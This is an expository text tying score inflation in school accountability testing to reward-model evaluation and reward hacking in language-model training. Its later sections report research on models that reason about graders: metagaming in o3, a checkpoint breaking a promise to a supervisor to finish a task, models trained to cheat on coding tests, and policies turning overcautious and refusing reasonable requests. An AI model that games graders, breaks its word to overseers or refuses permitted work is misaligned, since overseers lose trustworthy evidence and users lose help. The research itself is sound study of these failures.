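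Scores can be inflated even if every question on the test is excellent. In a second Education Week (2008) piece, Koretz argued that aligning a test with the curriculum doesn't prevent inflation if schools neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw. He was replying to people who defend teaching to the test on the ground that a closely aligned test covers what pupils should learn. Some of the worst inflation that researchers have found was on KIRIS, a test based on Kentucky's own standards.

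Coaching exploits features of a test that recur from year to year. If questions on right-angled triangles always use sides of 3, 4 and 5 or of 5, 12 and 13, pupils can memorise those two sets of numbers without learning Pythagoras' theorem. They would then fail a question about a triangle whose shorter sides are 4 and 6. Texas made coaching easier by publishing its questions after each round and writing new ones with very similar content and format. Coaching can therefore inflate scores even on questions that no pupil has seen before.

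Cheating is easier when teachers give the test to their own pupils, as in Texas. Klein and colleagues cite documented cases of cheating there and elsewhere, but they didn't measure how common it was. Schools can also change who takes the test. Holding weak pupils back a year raises the average in the grade they would have entered. Brian Jacob found in 2005 that special education placements increased when Chicago introduced accountability.

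Schools may also shift help to the pupils who will affect their results most. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach studied Chicago schools under a federal law that counted how many pupils reached a fixed standard. They found that pupils near the standard improved, while those at the bottom did no better or did worse. The improving pupils' scores may have been entirely accurate, but the pupils who got less attention were harmed, which is an example of Campbell's second claim.

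### Real gains under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and to impose sanctions on schools that made too little progress. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2010) examined whether the law had raised achievement. They used scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) so that preparation for the state tests would affect the results less.

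Other things had also changed, including national standards for teaching mathematics, so Dee and Jacob couldn't isolate the law's effect just by comparing scores before and after 2002. Some states already had similar accountability systems, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob projected the earlier score trends forward for these states and for the states new to accountability, then compared how far each group's later scores departed from its projection. For example, if scores rose 0.30 standard deviations above the projection in the states new to accountability and 0.10 above it in the others, the estimated effect would be 0.20.

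Dee and Jacob estimate that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved, mainly among low achievers, but they found no consistent effect on fourth-grade reading. Their design assumes that nothing else affected the two groups of states differently after 2002. They checked several factors that might have done so, including changes in which pupils took NAEP, and found no sign of bias.

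These gains don't conflict with the evidence of inflation. A school under pressure can teach more mathematics and also coach pupils for the test, and then its score rises for both reasons. Suppose $L$ is the improvement in skills that both tests cover, $S$ the improvement in skills that only the state test covers, $N$ the improvement in skills that only NAEP covers, and $I$ the inflation. The gains are then

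$$\Delta_{\text{state}} = L + S + I, \qquad \Delta_{\text{NAEP}} = L + N$$

and the difference between them is $S - N + I$. It equals the inflation only if $S$ and $N$ are the same. A state that begins teaching probability, and tests it more heavily than NAEP does, will show a larger gain on its own test because its pupils have learned probability. For this reason, Reardon and colleagues do not treat their 0.05 as a measure of inflation.

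Their results also show that an inflated measure can still be useful. NAEP tests only a sample of pupils, so its two-year changes for a single state are noisy, with a typical error of 0.047 standard deviations. State tests cover nearly every pupil, but their changes are too positive on average and partly specific to the test. The researchers corrected for both problems by shrinking each state's change towards the average, much as Kelley's formula does for one person's score. If a state's gain on its own test is 0.10 above average, this correction predicts a NAEP gain only about 0.026 above average. The corrected state results had a typical error of 0.033, smaller than NAEP's, and combining the two tests reduced it to 0.027. However, working out the correction required NAEP data.

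### Audit items inside the test

NAEP cannot show which schools have inflated scores because it reports no results for individual schools, tests only a few grades, and usually runs every two years. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed building the check into the state test. Their self-monitoring assessment mixes ordinary questions with audit items, which cover the same curriculum but avoid the features that coaches have learned to expect. In the triangle example, the ordinary item uses a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, and the audit item uses one whose two shorter sides are 4 and 6.

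Suppose that before the test carried any consequences, pupils answered 60% of the ordinary items and 50% of the audit items correctly. Three years later, they answer 80% and 58% correctly. Scores rose 20 points on the ordinary items and 8 on the audit items, so about 12 points of the 20-point gain are inflation. Differences in content are a less plausible explanation here than for a gap between a state test and NAEP, because both kinds of item test the same curriculum. Pupils also answer both kinds in one sitting, so they have no reason to try less hard on the audit items.

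Most states have no scores from before the consequences began, so they cannot tell how much of the final gap of 22 points is due to harder audit items. They can still compare schools. If two schools both get 80% of the ordinary items right, but one gets 58% of the audit items right and the other 70%, the first has probably inflated its scores more. The estimates would be rough for a small school, since 50 pupils answering four audit items each would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points from chance alone.

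Koretz, Jennings and colleagues later reported three pilot studies of New York's mathematics tests that found signs of score inflation. The pilots show that a state can run such a check, but three trials in one state are little evidence of how it would work once schools had got used to it. A federal grant from the Institute of Education Sciences, *Developing more effective test based accountability*, supported Koretz's research on inflation from 2011 to 2016.

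An audit item is useful only while teachers cannot predict it. If the triangle with sides of 4 and 6 appears every year, teachers will coach pupils to memorise its answer too. Scores on the audit items will then rise with the others, and the gap will close even though pupils have learned no more geometry. A state must therefore keep writing audit items that differ from earlier ones in new ways. Because the new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, it becomes harder to compare one year with the next. The state would need to try the new items first on pupils whose schools had not been preparing for its test, as Koretz and colleagues did in 1991 when they calibrated their new test in other districts.

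### Teaching and training

Training a policy is more like preparing pupils for a test than like faking answers on a personality test, because pupils usually learn something from the preparation. A policy can also make real gains even though the goal was a higher score.

For a reward model, the share of the gain that is real changes during training. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, suppose the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of $d$, the policy's distance from its starting point. The real share is then $1 - 0.4\log d$, which is 40% at the peak in quality and 17% at a $d$ of 8. By then the gold score is still 1.35 above its starting point, although training past the peak has made the answers worse. A developer who compared only the start and the end would correctly conclude that training had helped, but might miss that less training would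 have helped more. To find the peak, the developer has to check quality at several points during training.

The policy's answers can serve as an audit only if something other than the reward model judges them. Fresh human labels are the obvious choice, though they are costly and noisy, as NAEP results are for a single state. Work by Reardon and colleagues suggests using a small number of these labels to correct the cheaper reward scores. But their correction held up unevenly in years they hadn't used to estimate it, and a policy can change more between two checks than a state's schools do in two years.

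## Checking reward models on fixed test sets

To avoid paying for new human labels, developers usually check a reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answer pairs that people have already judged and that can be reused for every new model. They report the model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. RewardBench, a widely used audit set, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

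### What accuracy predicts

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined whether reward models with higher accuracy train better policies. They built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels at random for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, then optimized answers against it and computed

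$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are optimized against the proxy and against the gold model. If optimizing against the gold model raises the gold score by 2 points and optimizing against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the result is 0.75.

Accuracy's rank correlation with this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, although correlations of that size are fairly strong by most conventions. They worry that reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. They also averaged the reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52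 for PPO.

If noise were the reward models' only flaw, accuracy would predict the outcome much better. In the earlier model of quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy depends only on the reliability $\rho$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}}{180^\circ}$$

An accuracy of 75% implies a reliability of 0.5, so half of any rise in the score is real. At 80% accuracy, about 65% of it is. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can perform differently, although by this calculation they should do equally well. As best-of-n selection became stricter, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Some of the errors must therefore have been correlated with particular features of an answer.

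Testing a reward model on answers from the model that training will start from did not consistently improve the prediction. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. These answers still came from the model before optimization.

The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative on pairs of middling and poor answers. For PPO, it was most informative on pairs of excellent and middling answers, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards answers with high gold scores. An audit set that suits light optimization may therefore suit heavy optimization poorly. Scoring five answers to each prompt instead of two raised the correlations by only about 0.05.

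Human votes give a more realistic check than another reward model does. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), nine reward models each labelled answers to the same 8,000 prompts. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and another answer, at a randomly chosen rank, became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a copy of the starting model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from fixed pairs without scoring new answers during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

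The best predictor of a policy's rating was the reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same site. The correlation was 0.77 for overall accuracy and up to 0.80 for accuracy in the reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the starting model, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters). The best policy rated 38 points above the starting model, enough to win about 55% of comparisons against it.

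The negative result for RewardBench may be partly due to how Frick and colleagues chose the nine reward models. They picked popular models with high RewardBench scores, and a benchmark predicts less among models already selected for scoring well on it. Their positive result also calls for some caution because they compared many metrics and categories on only nine policies, and the best of many predictors looks better than it is. They trained the policies with DPO, which they note may be less prone to overoptimization than PPO, so their correlation may not hold for heavier training.

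MRMBench (2025), which tests reward models on several dimensions of preference separately, reports more favourable results. Across ten reward models, its scores correlated above 0.8 with the performance of the trained policies. This is evidence that a fixed test set can be a good guide to that performance, and that separate scores for different qualities may be more useful than a single accuracy figure. But ten reward models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.3 to 0.95, and for Frick and colleagues' 0.77 it runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The studies therefore don't contradict each other. They all suggest that accuracy before training gives some information about the outcome, but they tested too few reward models to establish how much.

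### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score, but training also depends on how much higher the score is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that if a reward model's scores vary little across the answers a policy is likely to write, training improves the policy very slowly, however accurate the reward model is. PPO raises an answer's probability more when its score is further above the average for the policy's answers, so when all the scores are close to that average, the updates are tiny.

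A small example shows the effect. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that achieves the best balance of score and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that a policy gives three answers of quality 0, 1 and 2 the same probability, for an average quality of 1. Reward model A scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one pair wrong. With $\beta$ at 1, A raises average quality to 1.007 and B raises it to 1.155.

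The order reverses under heavier optimization. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training against A raises average quality to 1.07, while training against B brings it back almost to 1, because the policy then nearly always gives the middle answer, which B scores highest. B is therefore more useful for light training and A for heavy training. A developer who chose by accuracy, which is 100% for A and 67% for B, would pick the better model only for heavy training.

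Multiplying A's scores by 100 would solve the problem here, since it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 100. A single multiplier helps less when a reward model's scores vary a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others, because a multiplier large enough for the prompts with little variation would cause heavy optimization on the rest.

The spread of the scores also depends on the policy. A reward model might distinguish well between clumsy and polished summaries but poorly between polished ones. A weak policy that writes both kinds would get a wide range of scores and learn quickly, while a strong policy that writes only polished summaries would get nearly equal scores and learn little. Razin and colleagues concluded that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.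 Accuracy on a fixed audit set can't capture this because it is calculated without using the policy.

### Correcting a known bias

Developers also use audit sets to check repairs. For example, when they find that a reward model favours long answers, they may adjust its scores and then confirm on the audit set that the preference is gone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analyses what such a check can establish.

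They distinguish two distributions. The audit distribution, $\mu_{\text{aud}}$, is the distribution of prompts and answers on which a developer tests the reward model. The policy-induced distribution, $\mu_\pi$, contains the answers that a policy $\pi$ itself gives to prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the source of the training prompts:

$$\mu_\pi(x,y) = \mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi(y|x)$$

A developer tests the correction on the first distribution, but it takes effect on the second.

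The basic correction works as follows. The developer lists measurable features of an answer, such as length and stated confidence, and finds the weighted sum of these features that best matches the scores on the audit distribution. If $\phi$ is length and $g$ is its weight in that sum, the corrected score is

$$M(r) = r - g\,\phi$$

If each extra 100 words adds half a point when the other features stay the same, the correction subtracts half a point per 100 words. On the audit distribution, the weight on length is then exactly zero and the other weights don't change. The corrected scores are certain to pass a test for length bias on that distribution, because the correction was calculated to remove the bias there.

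The trained policy may nevertheless turn out better or worse. To classify the possibilities, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained against the original scores with one trained against the corrected scores. They ask whether true quality changed, and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changed:

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
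|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a substitution, the pressure that used to make answers longer changes another feature of them instead. An overcorrection makes answers worse without shifting that pressure to another feature, for instance because length was partly a sign of useful detail.

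### Four policies with the same audit

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the audit distribution alone cannot distinguish these outcomes. Let $q$ be true quality and $\Phi$ the list of features, and let $B$ be any quantity calculated from the joint distribution of $r$, $M(r)$, $q$ and $\Phi$ under $\mu_{\text{aud}}$. Accuracy is one such quantity, and so are win rates, correlations and any combination of them. For every $\beta > 0$, there are four starting policies for which

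$$B^{(1)} = B^{(2)} = B^{(3)} = B^{(4)} \quad \text{for every } B$$

even though training against the corrected scores leads to a successful correction with one policy, a contaminated success with another, a substitution with another and an overcorrection with the last. Everything else is the same in the four cases, including the reward model, the correction and $\beta$. Since $B$ may depend on $q$, the result holds even for a developer who knows the true quality of every answer in the audit set.

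The proof gives each answer just three features. Call them length $l$, confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, where accuracy now means that the answer is factually right. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model adds up all three:

$$q = a, \qquad r = l + c + a, \qquad M(r) = c + a$$

On the audit distribution, the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In each starting policy's answers they have the same means and variances, but length may be correlated with confidence ($\rho_{lc}$) or with accuracy ($\rho_{la}$).

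Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean but doesn't change its spread. Each feature's mean shifts by its covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$. Training against the original scores therefore raises average accuracy by $(1+\rho_{la})/\beta$, because rewarding length also changes accuracy when the two are correlated. Training against the corrected scores raises it by $1/\beta$. The correction changes average accuracy by $-\rho_{la}/\beta$ and, by the same reasoning, average confidence by $-\rho_{lc}/\beta$. The table gives the four cases for $\beta = 1$. The proof also works with any other small positive number in place of the 0.1.

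| $\rho_{lc}$ | $\rho_{la}$ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the top row, the starting policy's long answers tend to be wrong, so it helps to stop rewarding length. In the bottom row, they tend to be right, so the bias towards length had been improving the policy by accident. In both rows, the original scores agree with true quality on 70% of pairs from the audit distribution, and the corrected scores agree on 75%. The developer sees accuracy go up and the length bias disappear, but has no way to tell that the policy will get worse in two of the four cases.

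The word "substitution" is a little awkward for this construction because confidence falls in both cases where it changes, but the definition includes changes in either direction. If $\rho_{lc}$ were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the rest of the proof would still work.

The example also applies to an uncorrected reward model. The original scores raise average accuracy by 0.5 with the first two starting policies and by 1.5 with the last. The same reward model, with the same audit results, can therefore be three times as useful for one policy as for another. Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the spread of the scores, whereas here the cause is what the rewarded features correlate with in the policy's own answers.

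In a companion theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can identify the outcome given a list of the unwanted features and the same information about answers from two trained policies, one trained against the original scores and one against the corrected scores. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and features between those two policies, and the developer can now measure both. In practice, the developer would have to train or at least simulate two policies and have someone judge their answers, which is the work that audit sets were meant to avoid.

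### A penalty on length

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the score for every 100 tokens. They ran 600 training steps with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, and repeated each setting four times. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU) and on free-form trivia questions (TriviaQA), for which each policy also stated its confidence.

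| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. But at the heavier setting, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong while stating more confidence in its answers. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence about 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

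The researchers suggest that the penalty removed hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens, and other studies have found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty and raise its reward score by dropping the hedges. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, for example by checking whether confidence affected the reward scores more after the penalty.

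The fall in accuracy is better established than the shift to confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The result also counts as a substitution only if confidence is treated as an unwanted feature, and confidence did carry some information about which answers were right. If it is treated as a useful feature, the same numbers describe an overcorrection. Either way, the penalty made the policy worse at trivia, and the length figures did not show this.

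The exact size of the loss is uncertain. With four runs per setting, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the heavier penalty is 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes at the lighter penalty were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment also covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published methods for removing length bias, using five reward models and best-of-n selection. One method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. On a general set of instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all the prompts were pooled. But best-of-n chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those the bias often changed direction. For one reward model, the correlation went from +0.09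 to −0.23, so a bias toward long answers became a stronger bias toward short ones.

On those instructions, the quality of the selected answers fell for two reward models, rose for two and hardly changed for the fifth. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of one reward model's selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. On the general instructions, it weakened the bias within prompts for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for four. Corrections can therefore improve the selected answers, but the pooled correlation did not show which ones would.

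### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None gave the evidence needed to establish a successful correction. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retest. Another twelve evaluated trained policies and reported an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen did not measure how quality changed in trained policies.

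These figures cover only what researchers reported, so they don't show that the corrections failed. Many of the twelve may have succeeded completely, and even a contaminated success leaves the policy better than it was. It is more worrying that none of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although many targeted length, which is plausibly connected to confidence.

A length correction might also affect flattery. The researchers collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour telling people that they did nothing wrong. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on a different measure of sycophancy, how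 often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. A correlation between two features therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will substitute one for the other.

### How far the theorem reaches

Lamparth and colleagues chose four starting policies so that the audit would fail to distinguish them, so their theorem shows that such cases can occur but not how often developers meet them. It is compatible with the correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between audit results and trained policies. For instance, if long answers are slightly inaccurate in nearly every policy that developers use, a length correction will nearly always help, and good audit results will usually precede good outcomes. Audit results are therefore evidence about training, but the strength of that evidence depends on an assumption about the policy, and the audit set can't test that assumption.

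The theorem shows that a larger or more varied audit set would not be enough on its own, because any set that leaves out the policy has the same weakness. The result is arguably close to obvious mathematically, since the four cases differ only in the starting policy and the audit contains no information about it. It matters in practice because leaderboards rank reward models without reference to any particular policy, and developers choose between them on that basis.

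The proof also depends on the audit answers coming from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy itself, and the developer knows $\beta$ and the true quality of each answer, the developer can estimate the outcome without any training by weighting each audit answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, which makes the sample resemble the trained policy's answers. This works for light optimization but fails for heavy optimization, because the trained policy then mostly writes answers that are very rare in the sample. An answer scored as highly as the best of 60,000 would hardly ever appear among 1,000 audit answers.

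Accuracy also doesn't measure the spread of the scores, whichever answers are in the test set. A correction usually changes this spread as well as the order of the scores. If it halves every difference between scores, accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as though the KL penalty had doubled. Part of any change in quality may then come from lighter optimization rather than from correcting the bias. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report the spread of the scores before and after a correction. They also recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies, through best-of-n or a short training run, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

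This remedy covers only the features someone thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained policies with a similar length penalty and a different reward model. The policies' answers still got worse late in training, because the policies had become too cautious and refused reasonable requests. Measuring length, confidence and sycophancy might not have revealed this.

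## Models that reason about what the grader wants

Nothing suggests that the policy that wrote the "pls halp" summaries had any representation of a rater. Newer language models, however, have been trained on text about reward models, hidden tests and safety evaluations, and some, while working on a task, write about what a grader probably checks. If that reasoning determines their answers, they resemble a job applicant who fakes a personality test much more than the earlier policy did.

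### Subjects who guess the purpose of a study

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people in experiments try to work out what the study is for and then behave accordingly. In his pilot work, subjects handed over their watches and received 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. Other subjects were told to tear up each sheet they finished, and they still kept going for hours. They later said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar. Each group had only three or four people, so these results are only illustrations.

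Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the hypothesis to the subject, including rumours, the laboratory and the procedure. For instance, a subject who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the score is supposed to change. If subjects respond mainly to such cues, the results won't carry over outside the laboratory.

To separate the cues from the treatment, Orne and a colleague left people alone for four hours in a well-lit room with water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button and other trappings of a sensory deprivation study. The second group had no button, and the researchers told them they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although neither group experienced sensory deprivation. Six of the differences were significant at the lenient 10% level, and the overall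 difference was highly significant.

Asking subjects what they had guessed was less reliable. Orne thought they were largely unaware of responding to the cues. They also knew that guessing the hypothesis could disqualify their results, and the experimenter didn't want to lose the data, so neither had much reason to bring up the guess, an arrangement Orne called a "pact of ignorance".

### How reward could strengthen such reasoning

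Orne's volunteers wanted the study to succeed, but a language model can learn to guess what the grader checks without that motive or a hidden goal of its own. When an answer scores well, PPO makes both the answer and the reasoning that led to it more probable. If guessing what the grader checks tends to raise the score, training will make the model do it more often.

A small advantage in reward would be enough to make reasoning about the grader much more common. Under the optimal policy for a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, a reward advantage of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of a type of answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose that 2% of answers initially involve reasoning about the grader, that this reasoning adds 0.25 points to the score, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The share then rises to about 20%.

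In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On ability tests, this share stayed at zero. But metagaming, their broader category for any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story that the task presents, increased on both kinds of test.

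On one task, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The increase is consistent with the argument about reward, but confirming that argument would require comparing the scores of training answers with and without metagaming.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment. The definition covers models that pursue reward for its own sake and models that pursue it for some further purpose. In an example from their post on the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive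 Beliefs* (2026), a late checkpoint (a saved version) of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

In that case the model wrote out its reasoning, but the researchers warn that written reasoning is a poor measure. A model can act on beliefs about the grader without stating them, and its written reasoning often has no clear connection to its final action. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, the model took such an action without writing about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because some models recognised the set-up as a test and sided with the user, expecting graders to reward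 that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only preferences and never showed a model acting on them. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If $R$ is the share of answers written in style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, the measure is

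$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\neg f$ is the opposite style. If the first copy uses style $f$ in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The two parties have to disagree, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it and adopt the style to please them. The logic resembles Orne's experiment with the panic button, since the task stays the same and only the subject's idea of it changes.

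The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average gap was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi model had learned to seek reward less strongly. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

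The team then tested four checkpoints from the o3 training run. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps among those three changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations but mixed on the other two.

The researchers also gave the model a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then needed that tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

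| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before fine-tuning as it did in the 87% condition, so most of the change came from the documents about honesty, which made the model keep its word. A good result on this test could just mean that the model expected honesty to score well.

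Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The documents described an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the results may not apply fully to RLHF. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways.

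### Awareness that stays out of the text

Other evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers used a tool that translates activations into sentences. They found that in some coding environments the model often represented that a grader would score its work, but almost never wrote this down. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, puts the share at about 24% of training episodes in the environments most open to exploitation. In about 6%, the model was considering how to satisfy the grader. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* puts the figure at about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading.

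To test whether this awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activations. In its messages to users, the model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell. The researchers did not measure other effects, but had the impression that the content of its solutions changed little. They studied a different version of the model from the one released. The translation tool's output sometimes contains fabrications, but simpler measurements of the activations agreed with it.

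A low rate of written reasoning about the grader is therefore hard to interpret. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader, and they could not yet tell which. Safety training didn't always reduce metagaming this much. On an impossible coding task the rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, and on a test of deliberate underperformance it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Metagaming appeared in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, though that figure counts only what the models wrote. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar objection to Anthropic's monitoring and concludes that some of the company's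 verdicts are more confident than its methods justify.

### Two routes to the same score

A high score can come from blind selection, in which training reinforces whatever happened to score well, or from a model that works out what the grader rewards and aims at it. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separates the two by how they respond to new evidence. A reflex left by blind selection persists after the reason for it has gone. He reports that Claude Fable 5 can accurately explain why its stylistic habits don't work on a particular user but keeps using them. A model that aims at reward adapts, as o3's late checkpoint did when its beliefs about the grader changed. METR, an evaluation group, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, but this doesn't show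 that Sol was aiming at reward, because a narrow habit can also produce cheating.

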